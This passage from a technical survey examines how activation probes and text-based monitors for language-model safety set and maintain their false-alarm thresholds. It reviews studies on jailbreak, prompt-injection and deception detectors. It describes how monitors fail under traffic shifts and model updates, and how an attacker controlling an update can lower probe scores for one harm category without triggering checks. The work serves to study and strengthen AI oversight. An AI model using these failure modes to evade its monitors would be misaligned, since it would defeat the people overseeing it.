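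Gao set a threshold this strict on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data. Gao had 69 benign inputs for calibration, so a 5% FPR target required setting the threshold at the highest benign score, which gives an average FPR of 1/70, or 1.4%. On the test data, the activation probe flagged 1.0% of benign inputs and caught 50% of high-stakes ones, despite an AUROC of 0.945. In a separate task, predicting refusals, Gao had 372 benign requests and could use the 12th-highest score for the same target, with an average FPR of 3.2%. More benign examples let a developer choose a threshold with an average FPR closer to the target, but they cannot make the probe separate the classes better.

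### Why the benign examples must be new

The Beta result assumes that the developer fixed the probe before looking at the threshold set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) therefore uses separate data for training and for the threshold. Using the same benign examples for both the direction and the threshold can fail badly in high dimensions, though a developer who has few examples may be tempted to do it.

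The round-noise example from the section on sample size has 4,096 coordinates, 20 examples per class and a gap of 10. Each benign example contributes a twentieth of the benign mean. The direction w points away from that mean, so it also points slightly away from each of the 20 examples and lowers their scores by about 4,096/20 = 205 each. The scores of new benign prompts have a standard deviation of only √509.6 = 22.6, so the 20 examples score about nine standard deviations too low. If we reuse them to set the threshold and place it at their highest score, the probe will flag practically every new benign prompt. The effect is smaller in models whose activations vary mainly along a few directions, but it still pushes the threshold down.

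Tied scores are a lesser problem. Gao proves that the Beta result becomes an upper bound if several examples share the threshold score and the probe flags only prompts strictly above it. A linear probe seldom produces ties, but a language model asked for a probability often does. In Bista and colleagues' tests on 39,935 emails, GPT-4o gave only ten different values. With so few values, the threshold cannot be adjusted finely. The conformal threshold for a 1% target had an FPR of 0.1% and caught 56% of phishing and spam, while a threshold tuned on validation data had an FPR of 1.5% and caught 89%. Averaging three randomised answers per email produced 105 different values and raised the conformal threshold's detection rate to 73%, at an FPR of 0.5%.

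### What counts as one example

The browser agent's test data was short of benign examples even though it contained 2,237 rows, one for each action, from 173 completed runs. Gao counted task templates instead of rows, because actions from the same task have similar content and therefore similar scores. Suppose a developer has 300 benign rows from ten tasks, 30 from each. If the rows were independent, they would be enough for a 1% target. But if all the rows from a task have nearly the same score, the developer in effect has ten examples, which cannot support a target below 26%.

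The right unit also depends on what a false alarm costs. If any alarm during a task sends the whole task to a human reviewer, the relevant FPR is the share of benign tasks with at least one alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define the false-alarm risk of a text monitor in this way, counting an alarm at any step of a safe output. When a monitor checks a task n times, each time with false-alarm rate p, and the checks are independent, the rate per task is

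1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks flagged, at 5% per check | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Checks within a task are rarely independent. With a 5% false alarm rate per check and ten checks per task, the rate per task can range from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if false alarms never coincide. The developer therefore can't calculate the rate per task from the rate per check alone, however precisely they have measured it.

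*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways to limit false alarms in a detector that checks an image generator at every generation step. One divides the false-alarm budget by the number of steps. The other uses the highest score from each benign run as a single example, so the Beta result applies with m equal to the number of runs, however the steps depend on each other.

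If a safety probe checks each task ten times and has a 5% budget per task, dividing the budget equally leaves 0.5% per check. Certifying that rate at even one check takes 598 benign tasks. The method based on the highest score needs only 59, but its threshold is specific to the way the system runs. If an operator later allows twice as many actions per task, each benign task has more chances to produce a high score, and the old threshold no longer guarantees 5%.

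Gao had a related problem with an agent that could attempt the same task up to ten times. In the main analysis, Gao treated all attempts at a task as one unit and had 100 benign examples for setting the threshold. When Gao instead used a single attempt per task, only four of the ten choices left enough benign examples for a 5% target.

### A percentile over tokens instead of replies

Code can also set a threshold using the wrong unit. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, a version of which appears in several of the studies above. The published method averages the probe's scores over the tokens of each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of benign replies exceed it. The released code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all benign replies. Cooney and colleagues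 could reproduce the published performance only by copying this step. When they corrected it, the TPR on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Both rules use a 99th percentile, but the pooled rule takes it over individual token scores and the other takes it over reply averages. These percentiles generally differ, and either can be the higher one. Suppose every benign reply has 100 tokens, whose scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile of the token scores is 2.33. The reply averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so their 99th percentile is 0.23, and the pooled rule's threshold is far too high.

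Replies of unequal length can reverse this. Suppose 95 benign replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and five have ten tokens each, all scoring 5. The high-scoring tokens are 0.3% of the total, so the pooled percentile is 0. A threshold of 0 flags the five short replies, giving an FPR of 5% instead of 1%. Counting each reply once gives a threshold of 5 and no false alarms on this set.

In the actual replication, the correction lowered the TPR, so it must have raised the threshold. Cooney and colleagues do not explain why the pooled percentile was lower, and unequal lengths are only one possibility. They wrote that one might not have expected the difference to matter much, but noted that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also found thresholds unstable and that changing the layer, for example, greatly changed the detection rate.

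### Thresholds fitted on a handful of models

Some tools apply a threshold to whole models, so each model counts as only one example. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents a scanner that checks whether someone has removed the safety training from a downloaded model. For each of three concepts, including harmful content, the scanner runs 16 contrast pairs through the model and computes a difference-of-means direction. It measures how many standard deviations apart the two classes lie along that direction. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, between 2.0 and 3.5 is a warning, and below 2.0 is critical.

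Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, derived these limits from 14 models and evaluated the scanner on the same 14. To test how well the limits generalise, Messenger left out one model at a time, recomputed the limits from the other 13 and classified the one left out. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 88%). This interval may be too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and several of them are variants of Llama-3.1-8B. The limit for passing ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out. Google's announcement listed typical separations for each category of model, all on the expected side of the limits, but did not report accuracy on left-out models.

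Two of the four errors are arguably faults in the labels. The scanner rated as critical a Mistral model labeled safety-trained, which complied with 95% of harmful requests, and a Llama model labeled as needing only a warning, which complied with 93%. The other two errors were real misses. A Gemma model and a Llama model, both modified to stop refusing, passed with separations of 4.54 and 5.45 and complied with 100% and 97% of harmful requests. Any limit on separation that caught either model would also have flagged some properly trained models. For example, a limit high enough to catch the Llama model would have flagged Llama-3.2-1B, which had a separation of 4.55.

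The separations are uncertain because they come from so few pairs. Messenger redrew the 16 pairs at random, with replacement, 1,000 times for each model and concept. The resulting 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, and 26 of the 42 included the pass limit of 3.5. The original values also tended to be too high, which Messenger attributes to using the same pairs to choose the direction and measure the separation. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. By that standard, four of the six safety-trained models that passed would fail.

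The formula for the minimum sample size applies to models as well as prompts. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the scanner wrongly flags at most 5% of properly trained models needs 59 independent examples of such models. Messenger had seven, including the Mistral model that complied with nearly every harmful request.

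## Does a threshold hold when the traffic or the model changes?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that new benign prompts come from the same source as the threshold set and pass through the same model. But users also send other kinds of prompts, and developers replace the model with newer versions. Either change can shift the scores while the threshold stays fixed.

### How a shift in scores changes the false-alarm rate

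Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of τ = 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. If the mean then moves to μ and the standard deviation to σ, the rate becomes

FPR = 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the FPR to 3.4%, and a shift of a full one raises it to 9.2%. A wider spread also pushes more scores past a fixed threshold. With σ = 1.25 and no shift, the FPR is 3.1%, and with a shift of one half as well it is 7.2%.

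AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. The table adds harmful prompts with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Its last column gives the TPR after the developer moves the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%.

| Change | FPR | TPR | AUROC | TPR after re-setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 | 75% |
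| all scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 | 75% |
| all scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 | 75% |
| all scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 | 75% |
| all scores multiplied by 1.25 | 3.1% | 87% | 0.98 | 75% |
| only benign scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 | 37% |

A model update changes the activations of both harmful and benign prompts, so it can shift both sets of scores by a similar amount. If it does, a new threshold restores the probe's original performance. New traffic may change only the benign prompts. If the new prompts score higher, and so closer to the attacks, a threshold that restores the original false-alarm rate will miss more attacks.

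Falling scores are harder to notice than rising ones, because the probe raises fewer false alarms while it misses more attacks. Strict FPR targets are also more sensitive to shifts in the scores. An upward shift of one standard deviation multiplies an FPR of 1% by 9.2 and an FPR of 5% by 5.2.

### Thresholds on new traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how new traffic affects logistic-regression probes in four chat models. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions from Dolly and applied it to real users' benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. They then reset the threshold on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. At both thresholds, they measured the average TPR across twelve families of jailbreaks.

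| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The ToxicChat thresholds reduced the FPR on held-out ToxicChat prompts to between 3% and 6%, but detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The higher detection rates had come with an FPR above 5% on this traffic. On Llama-2, for example, when the probe caught 95% of the attacks, it also flagged one in five of ToxicChat's benign prompts.

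Setting a threshold on only 200 prompts introduces a large sampling error, but that error alone does not explain these results. The researchers estimate that chance alone could raise the FPR to about 9%, and all eight rates in the table are higher. They also set thresholds for MTK, the nearest-neighbour detector, on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. Those thresholds gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number. The researchers did not repeat this control on the linear probes.

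One reason for the mismatch is that the probes' direction set contained 300 other Dolly prompts, labelled benign. New Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the only reason, because Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a detector that uses only perplexity, without reference prompts, and it flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat at its Dolly threshold. Presumably real users write less predictable text than the people who wrote Dolly's prompts. Thresholds set on ToxicChat and WildChat transferred better between those two datasets than Dolly's did to either, though not exactly.

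Unsafe prompts from a new source can also score differently. For each of his four base-model probes, Tsatsos found the threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which tend to score lower.

Part of this gap probably comes from setting the threshold on training data, because Tsatsos had trained these probes on all of XSTest. At the default threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the same toxic prompts, so the XSTest threshold must have been well above zero.

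Even a threshold with a statistical guarantee can fail on new tasks. Gao tested a probe with such a threshold on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools. The probe read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after a tool returned text with a hidden instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow it. In this experiment, which the previous section also describes, Gao treated ten attempts at a task as one unit, so a flag on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm.

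For a 10% target, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest score from 100 calibration cases. With 95% confidence, the true FPR at this threshold would be at most 8.9% if the test cases came from the same distribution. On the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that if the distributions matched, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, allowing for sampling error in the threshold. The test cases involved different user tasks from the calibration cases, but Gao does not identify which difference raised the scores. A monitor that used the visible text instead of activations had an FPR of 20% at the same target, so the problem was not specific to the probe.

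The threshold for a 5% target, set at the second-highest calibration score, gave no false alarms on the test. All 14 false alarms therefore came from cases whose highest safe score lay between the second- and fifth-highest calibration scores, a range expected to hold about 3% of benign cases. With so many cases in a narrow range, a small change in the scores or the threshold can change the FPR a lot.

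Thresholds held better in two of Gao's other tests. At a 10% target, the FPR was 2.0% on the high-stakes data and 6.4% on refusal prediction, counting only requests that the training data did not contain. A fixed threshold can hold on new prompts, but the calibration data alone is not enough to predict whether it will.

### Thresholds after a model update

Shire and Kim kept the prompts the same and changed the model. They trained a probe on the older version, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer version. They tested 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. To average out sampling error, they split the benign prompts into threshold and test sets in 1,000 different ways.

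The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of the cases.

| Update | FPR multiplied by | TPR, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to its chat version | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
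| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier of 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures.) The TPR also rose, which is consistent with all the scores shifting together. If the scores are normally distributed, the change in FPR corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations for benign prompts, and the change in TPR to a shift of about 1.1 for harmful ones.

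The second Mistral update lowered the probe's scores. False alarms almost disappeared, but the detection rate halved. An operator who monitored only complaints about false alarms might have mistaken this for an improvement.

Turning a base model into a chat model may shift the FPR more than updating a model that already follows instructions, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the study's first phase, where most updates were of the first kind, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second phase, where nearly all were of the second kind, it doubled or halved in only three of nine. But Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text in the first phase and used their proper chat format in the second, so the format could explain the difference. The results also depended on which tokens the probes used. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read the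 end of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, no FPR doubled and three fell by more than half.

With a 5% target, the FPR at least doubled in only five of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. This fits the calculation above, in which the same shift raises the FPR by a smaller factor when the target is looser. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same problem as the linear probe. Its FPR at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

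The type of training can matter more than its amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two datasets for 25 steps each. At the worst layer, the FPR was 1.6 times the target after training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and 21 times the target after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer. Safety training had moved benign prompts towards the harmful end of the probe's direction. Longer training did not increase the damage, but each result comes from a single training run.

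To test whether a shift and a change in spread explain the new rates, the researchers adjusted each old benign score f to match the mean and standard deviation of the new scores:

f̃ = μ₁ + (f − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the values before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The predicted FPR is the share of adjusted scores that reach the old threshold. In the second phase, which covered 63 combinations of update and layer, the predicted change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of combinations, compared with 73% when only the mean was adjusted. Among the 22 combinations where the FPR had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% and 41%, so the change in spread mattered. The method uses the post-update scores of the same prompts whose FPR it predicts, so it can explain a change but not forecast one.

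Tsatsos's results on updated models look more reassuring, mainly because he judged the probes by AUROC. He applied each base-model probe to two later models, the developer's chat version and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning text generated by its larger model R1. AUROC hardly changed on XSTest and changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

AUROC held up even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes formed round clouds of points, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. By this estimate, probes on the distilled models should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation. They kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the score. Across models, the angle did not predict the change in AUROC.

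At the default threshold, however, the distilled models produced more false alarms. The probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on these models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Shire and Kim saw a larger jump after the worst Mistral update. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%. In these studies, a probe could keep its ranking through an update and still need a new threshold.

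### Checking and re-setting the threshold

A developer who checks an updated probe only by its AUROC will miss most of these failures. Shire and Kim tested a rule that raises a warning if AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70, using 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. The rule caught 1.9% of the combinations in which the FPR had doubled or halved.

Running stored benign prompts through the new model and counting how many reach the old threshold worked far better. This caught 93.6% of the damaged combinations and cleared 88.6% of the undamaged ones. Estimating the FPR from the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores, with the bell-curve formula above, did about as well, catching 91.8% and clearing 89.8%. A general statistical test for any change in the score distribution caught slightly more of the damaged combinations but also flagged nearly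 half of the undamaged ones.

If the rate has changed, the developer can rescore the same stored prompts and apply the quantile rule to the new scores. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases. This method needs no new labels, but the developer must have kept the prompts, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold. The stored set must also be secure, because a few harmful prompts in it can disable the threshold.

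Re-setting the threshold did not always restore detection. After the worst Mistral update, it still left the TPR at 35% on Aegis, down from 40%, and at 63% on WildGuardMix, down from 71%. In the other cases, the TPR stayed close to its old value or rose. More elaborate repairs were less dependable. Shire and Kim fitted linear maps from the new model's activations back to the old model's. These maps preserved AUROC, but with the less constrained type, the FPR still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases.

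Re-setting the threshold on stored benign prompts corrects for a change in the model but not for a change in traffic. Shire and Kim point to a concurrent anonymous study in which re-setting the threshold restored the false positive rate only when the benign prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. After a change in traffic, the developer needs recent prompts, and someone has to check that they are benign.

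If an operator avoids this work by keeping the share of all traffic that the probe flags constant, the probe will catch a smaller share of attacks when attacks become more common. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the probe has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 40%. It then flags 1.39% of all prompts. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the same threshold flags 2.95%, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to get back to 1.39%. When Shire and Kim simulated this change in traffic together with a model update, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the TPR to between 20% and 32%.

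Benign prompts also cannot reveal a loss of detection for one type of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts. The attack succeeded for one of the three categories they tried, in three of five training runs. In those runs, detection of that category fell by at least ten percentage points, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimate from benign scores gave a warning. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected all three successful attacks, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

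### When a new threshold does not help

A new threshold cannot improve how a probe ranks inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) illustrates this with four prompt-injection detectors that read text instead of activations. Three are small classifiers (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2), and the fourth is the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, used to judge whether a text contains an injection. Biswas set each threshold for a 1% FPR on ordinary benign prompts and then tested the detectors on other kinds of input.

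In the hardest test, 150 emails and tables contained an instruction to change the form of the model's answer, for example by translating it or replacing words with emoji. Another 778 documents had no such instruction. For the three small classifiers, Biswas also found the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on these benign documents.

| Detector | AUROC | Benign documents flagged, old threshold | Attacks caught, old threshold | Attacks caught, new threshold |
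|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.42 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 0.63 | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 0.59 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.91 | 0.1% | 19.5% | – |

The small classifiers barely ranked the attacks above the benign documents, and ProtectAI-v2 tended to rank the attacks lower. At the old threshold, ProtectAI-v2 caught 31% of the attacks but also flagged 40% of the benign documents. When the threshold was reset to restore a 1% false positive rate, it caught almost none of the attacks. It was not a weak detector in general, since it had an AUROC of 0.99 on jailbreaks and caught 86% of them at either threshold.

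Biswas traced ProtectAI-v2's failure to the surrounding text. The classifier gave the harmless-sounding instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside a document. Length did not explain the drop, since an instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Moving the threshold cannot correct for this, because the document lowers the attack's score.

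The judge ranked the attacks well but still missed 80% of them. It flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents against a target of 1%, so its threshold was too high for this data. Biswas therefore calls this purely a calibration problem, which seems too optimistic for a 1% target. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.91 allows a TPR of only about 33% at a 1% FPR, and about 73% at 10%. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but at a 1% FPR the judge would probably still miss most of them.

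Detectors that read activations can also rank attacks poorly or have a misplaced threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe ranked SAA jailbreaks in Llama-3 poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.59, while MTK ranked them well but scored most of them just below its threshold. To tell which problem a probe has, a developer can re-set the threshold on recent benign prompts and measure the TPR on labelled attacks. If the TPR is still too low at an FPR the operator can accept, the probe needs a better direction, which requires changing the direction set or the activations the probe reads.

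## How should a probe's generalisation be tested and reported?

A developer needs to test both a probe's direction and its threshold to tell which one is causing errors. Studies of probes often report mainly AUROC, but an operator uses a single threshold and can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. At that threshold, a probe with a high AUROC can miss nearly every attack.

### How a high AUROC can coexist with missed attacks

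MTK, the nearest-neighbour jailbreak detector described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA jailbreaks in Llama-2. But when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on real users' prompts to give a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 11.4% of the jailbreaks.

The two figures are compatible because 1 − AUROC is the share of benign prompts that outscore an attack, averaged over all attacks, which here is 5.8%. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector catches an attack only if fewer than 5% of benign prompts outscore it. If all the attacks have similar scores and about 6% of benign prompts score higher, the detector misses every attack. The table compares three invented sets of attack scores, each with an AUROC of 0.942.

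| Scores of the attacks | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bell curve as wide as the benign one | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| All just below the top 5.8% of benign scores | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 88.4% above every benign score, the rest spread like benign scores | 89% | 89% | 90% |

MTK's scores for SAA were bunched together. As the measured FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100%.

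Linear probes also catch far fewer attacks at strict thresholds than their AUROC suggests. Across twelve jailbreak families, Tehabsim and colleagues' logistic-regression probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the model, but caught only 19% to 42% of attacks at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The Vicuna probe caught fewer attacks than the Mistral probe (19% against 29%), even though its mean AUROC was slightly higher (0.889 against 0.881).

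Gao reports a starker contrast on the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed an injection. Part of this contrast arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold limits false alarms over ten attempts at a task, which is stricter. Gao's main monitor, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 on whole cases and caught two of the 38.

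Choosing a probe by its AUROC can therefore select the wrong one. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for a 5% FPR limit lowered the TPR, so this is only an example of how AUROC can fall while performance at a chosen threshold improves.

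AUROC is still worth reporting, because a badly placed threshold can hide useful information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. When asked about sycophancy, it nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 0.50. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83.

### Hold out whole datasets

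On a random split, a probe can score well just by detecting a prompt's source. The leave-one-dataset-out method that Fomin adapted for prompt-attack probes avoids this. With K datasets, the developer trains K probes and tests each on the dataset left out of its training data.

A report should give each of the K results as well as their average. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's mean accuracy was 80.6% with datasets weighted equally and 81.8% with datasets weighted by size, but accuracy on single datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. The worst result is a better guide to risk than the average, because an attacker can choose the kind of attack that the probe handles badly.

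Eleven of Fomin's 17 test datasets contain only one class, so AUROC can't be calculated on each of them alone. The developer can report the TPR or the FPR for these instead. Pooling all the held-out predictions gives an overall AUROC, but the scores come from 17 differently trained probes and may not be on the same scale.

When a dataset is held out of training for testing, related datasets should be held out with it. Fomin merged two collections of password-extraction attacks because they used the same system prompts. Exact repeats are also a risk. In the public data that Gao used for predicting refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Removing them barely changed the results in this case, lowering the TPR of Gao's combined text-and-activation monitor from 71.9% to 70.7% at the 5% threshold. Even without repeats, holding out datasets measures only the differences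 between the datasets a developer has. Fomin warns that it will underestimate how much performance drops in deployment if the datasets' creators built them in similar ways.

### Keep test data out of every choice

If a developer tries every layer and reports the best test result, that result is partly due to luck. Tsatsos avoided this by choosing the layer without using the prompts in the final test. He divided XSTest into eight groups of prompts and held out each in turn. With the other seven, he trained on six and tested on the seventh in rotation, chose the layer with the best average, and then tested the probe on the held-out group. In Qwen2.5-14B, the chosen layer varied from 27 to 45 depending on which group was held out. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses the same kind of nested selection for the same reason.

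By contrast, *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, states that it chose two settings on its evaluation data. Its best listed AUROC, 0.884, is therefore optimistic, but probably only slightly, because there were 2,700 test responses.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the size of this bias on 2,047 tabular datasets. Picking the best of ten configurations by test performance raised the reported AUROC by an average of 0.040 compared with picking one at random. Some of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Computing normalisation statistics from the training and test data together changed the AUROC by less than 0.001. But Roth's random splits kept class proportions similar between the training and test data, so they could not reveal the errors that normalisation causes when the share of harmful prompts changes.

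The threshold should also come from data outside the test set, preferably from a different source. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes using ordinary benign prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts. This shows whether the threshold still works when the traffic changes.

### Compare the probe with simpler classifiers

A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's performance a much simpler classifier could match. It must use the same training and test splits as the probe, and some effort should go into making it strong. On XSTest, Tsatsos's baseline had an AUROC of 0.68 with single words and 0.73 with short sequences of characters, so using only the single-word version would have exaggerated the probes' advantage.

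*Represented but misread* (2026) probes models for information about a text's authorship and compares its probes with four baselines on the same splits. The baselines use character sequences, word sequences, surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the token embeddings before any layer has processed them. The paper also repeats the test with shuffled labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance, so a better result would suggest a leak between training and test data.

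Some confounds need a baseline designed to detect them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained probes to detect prompt injections against an agent that browses websites. For text injections, a classifier that used only four numbers, including the change in prompt length, had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. Every injection lengthened its prompt, while the clean prompts were unchanged. A deployed monitor would not know the original length, but the result shows that this test could not measure whether the probes recognised malicious content.

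The probe's AUROC was 0.998 on injections displayed as a banner on a screenshot. Li and colleagues then replaced the malicious text with gibberish and kept the banner's position, font and colour. The probe could not reliably rank the malicious banners above the gibberish ones. The 0.998 may therefore mostly reflect the presence of a banner, although 20 test tasks are too few to prove that the probe ignored the content.

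A probe's lead over a baseline shows only that it predicts better than that baseline, not that the activations contain information missing from the text. As Gao points out, a model computes its activations from the text, so an ideal text classifier could match any probe that uses them.

### Test false alarms on ordinary and difficult prompts

The benign test prompts should resemble the traffic the probe will monitor, because thresholds set on curated instructions often fail on real users' prompts. Kramár and colleagues used traffic from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. A small test set gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If a probe flags five of 500 benign prompts, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%.

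Ordinary traffic contains few harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so a probe should be tested on these separately. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate a set of them, such as a question about how hackers carried out a well-known data breach. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.7% of these difficult ones and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A combined rate would depend mostly on how many of each kind the test included.

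### Give detection rates by category and repeat the draw

A mean true positive rate (TPR) can hide an attack family that the probe misses entirely. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-2 caught most attacks at a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, but almost no SAA prompts. They recommend reporting the TPR for each family at a stated FPR, preferably 1%.

False alarms can cluster too. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor had an overall FPR of 2.7% at its 5% threshold, but all its false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the FPR was 14.3%.

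All these figures describe a probe built from one sample of calibration data. To measure how much they depend on that sample, the developer can draw new calibration sets from the same sources, rebuild the probe, reset the threshold and repeat the test on the same prompts. The report should give the spread of both the AUROC and the TPR for each category. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests of MTK on Mistral, the average AUROC stayed fairly stable across draws, but the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%.

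### Why cross-validation intervals are too narrow

When researchers divide their data into K folds and test on each in turn, the training sets overlap, so the K results are not independent. Researchers often compute a confidence interval as if the results were independent. In Tsatsos's test, any two of the eight probes shared six of their seven training groups, so a quirk in one group could affect several results at once.

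If any two fold results have correlation ρ, the usual estimate of the variance of their mean is too small by a factor of

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ)

The numerator accounts for correlated errors not averaging out, and the denominator accounts for correlated results varying less among themselves than independent ones would. With eight folds and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 2.4/0.8 = 3, so the interval should be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide. The developer can't just apply this correction, because ρ is unknown. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single round of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of the variance.

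Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a case much like a small direction set, with 90 examples and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Across Roth's datasets, nominal 95% intervals from five folds contained the AUROC measured on separate data only 55% of the time. That AUROC was also an estimate, so its sampling error probably explains some of the misses.

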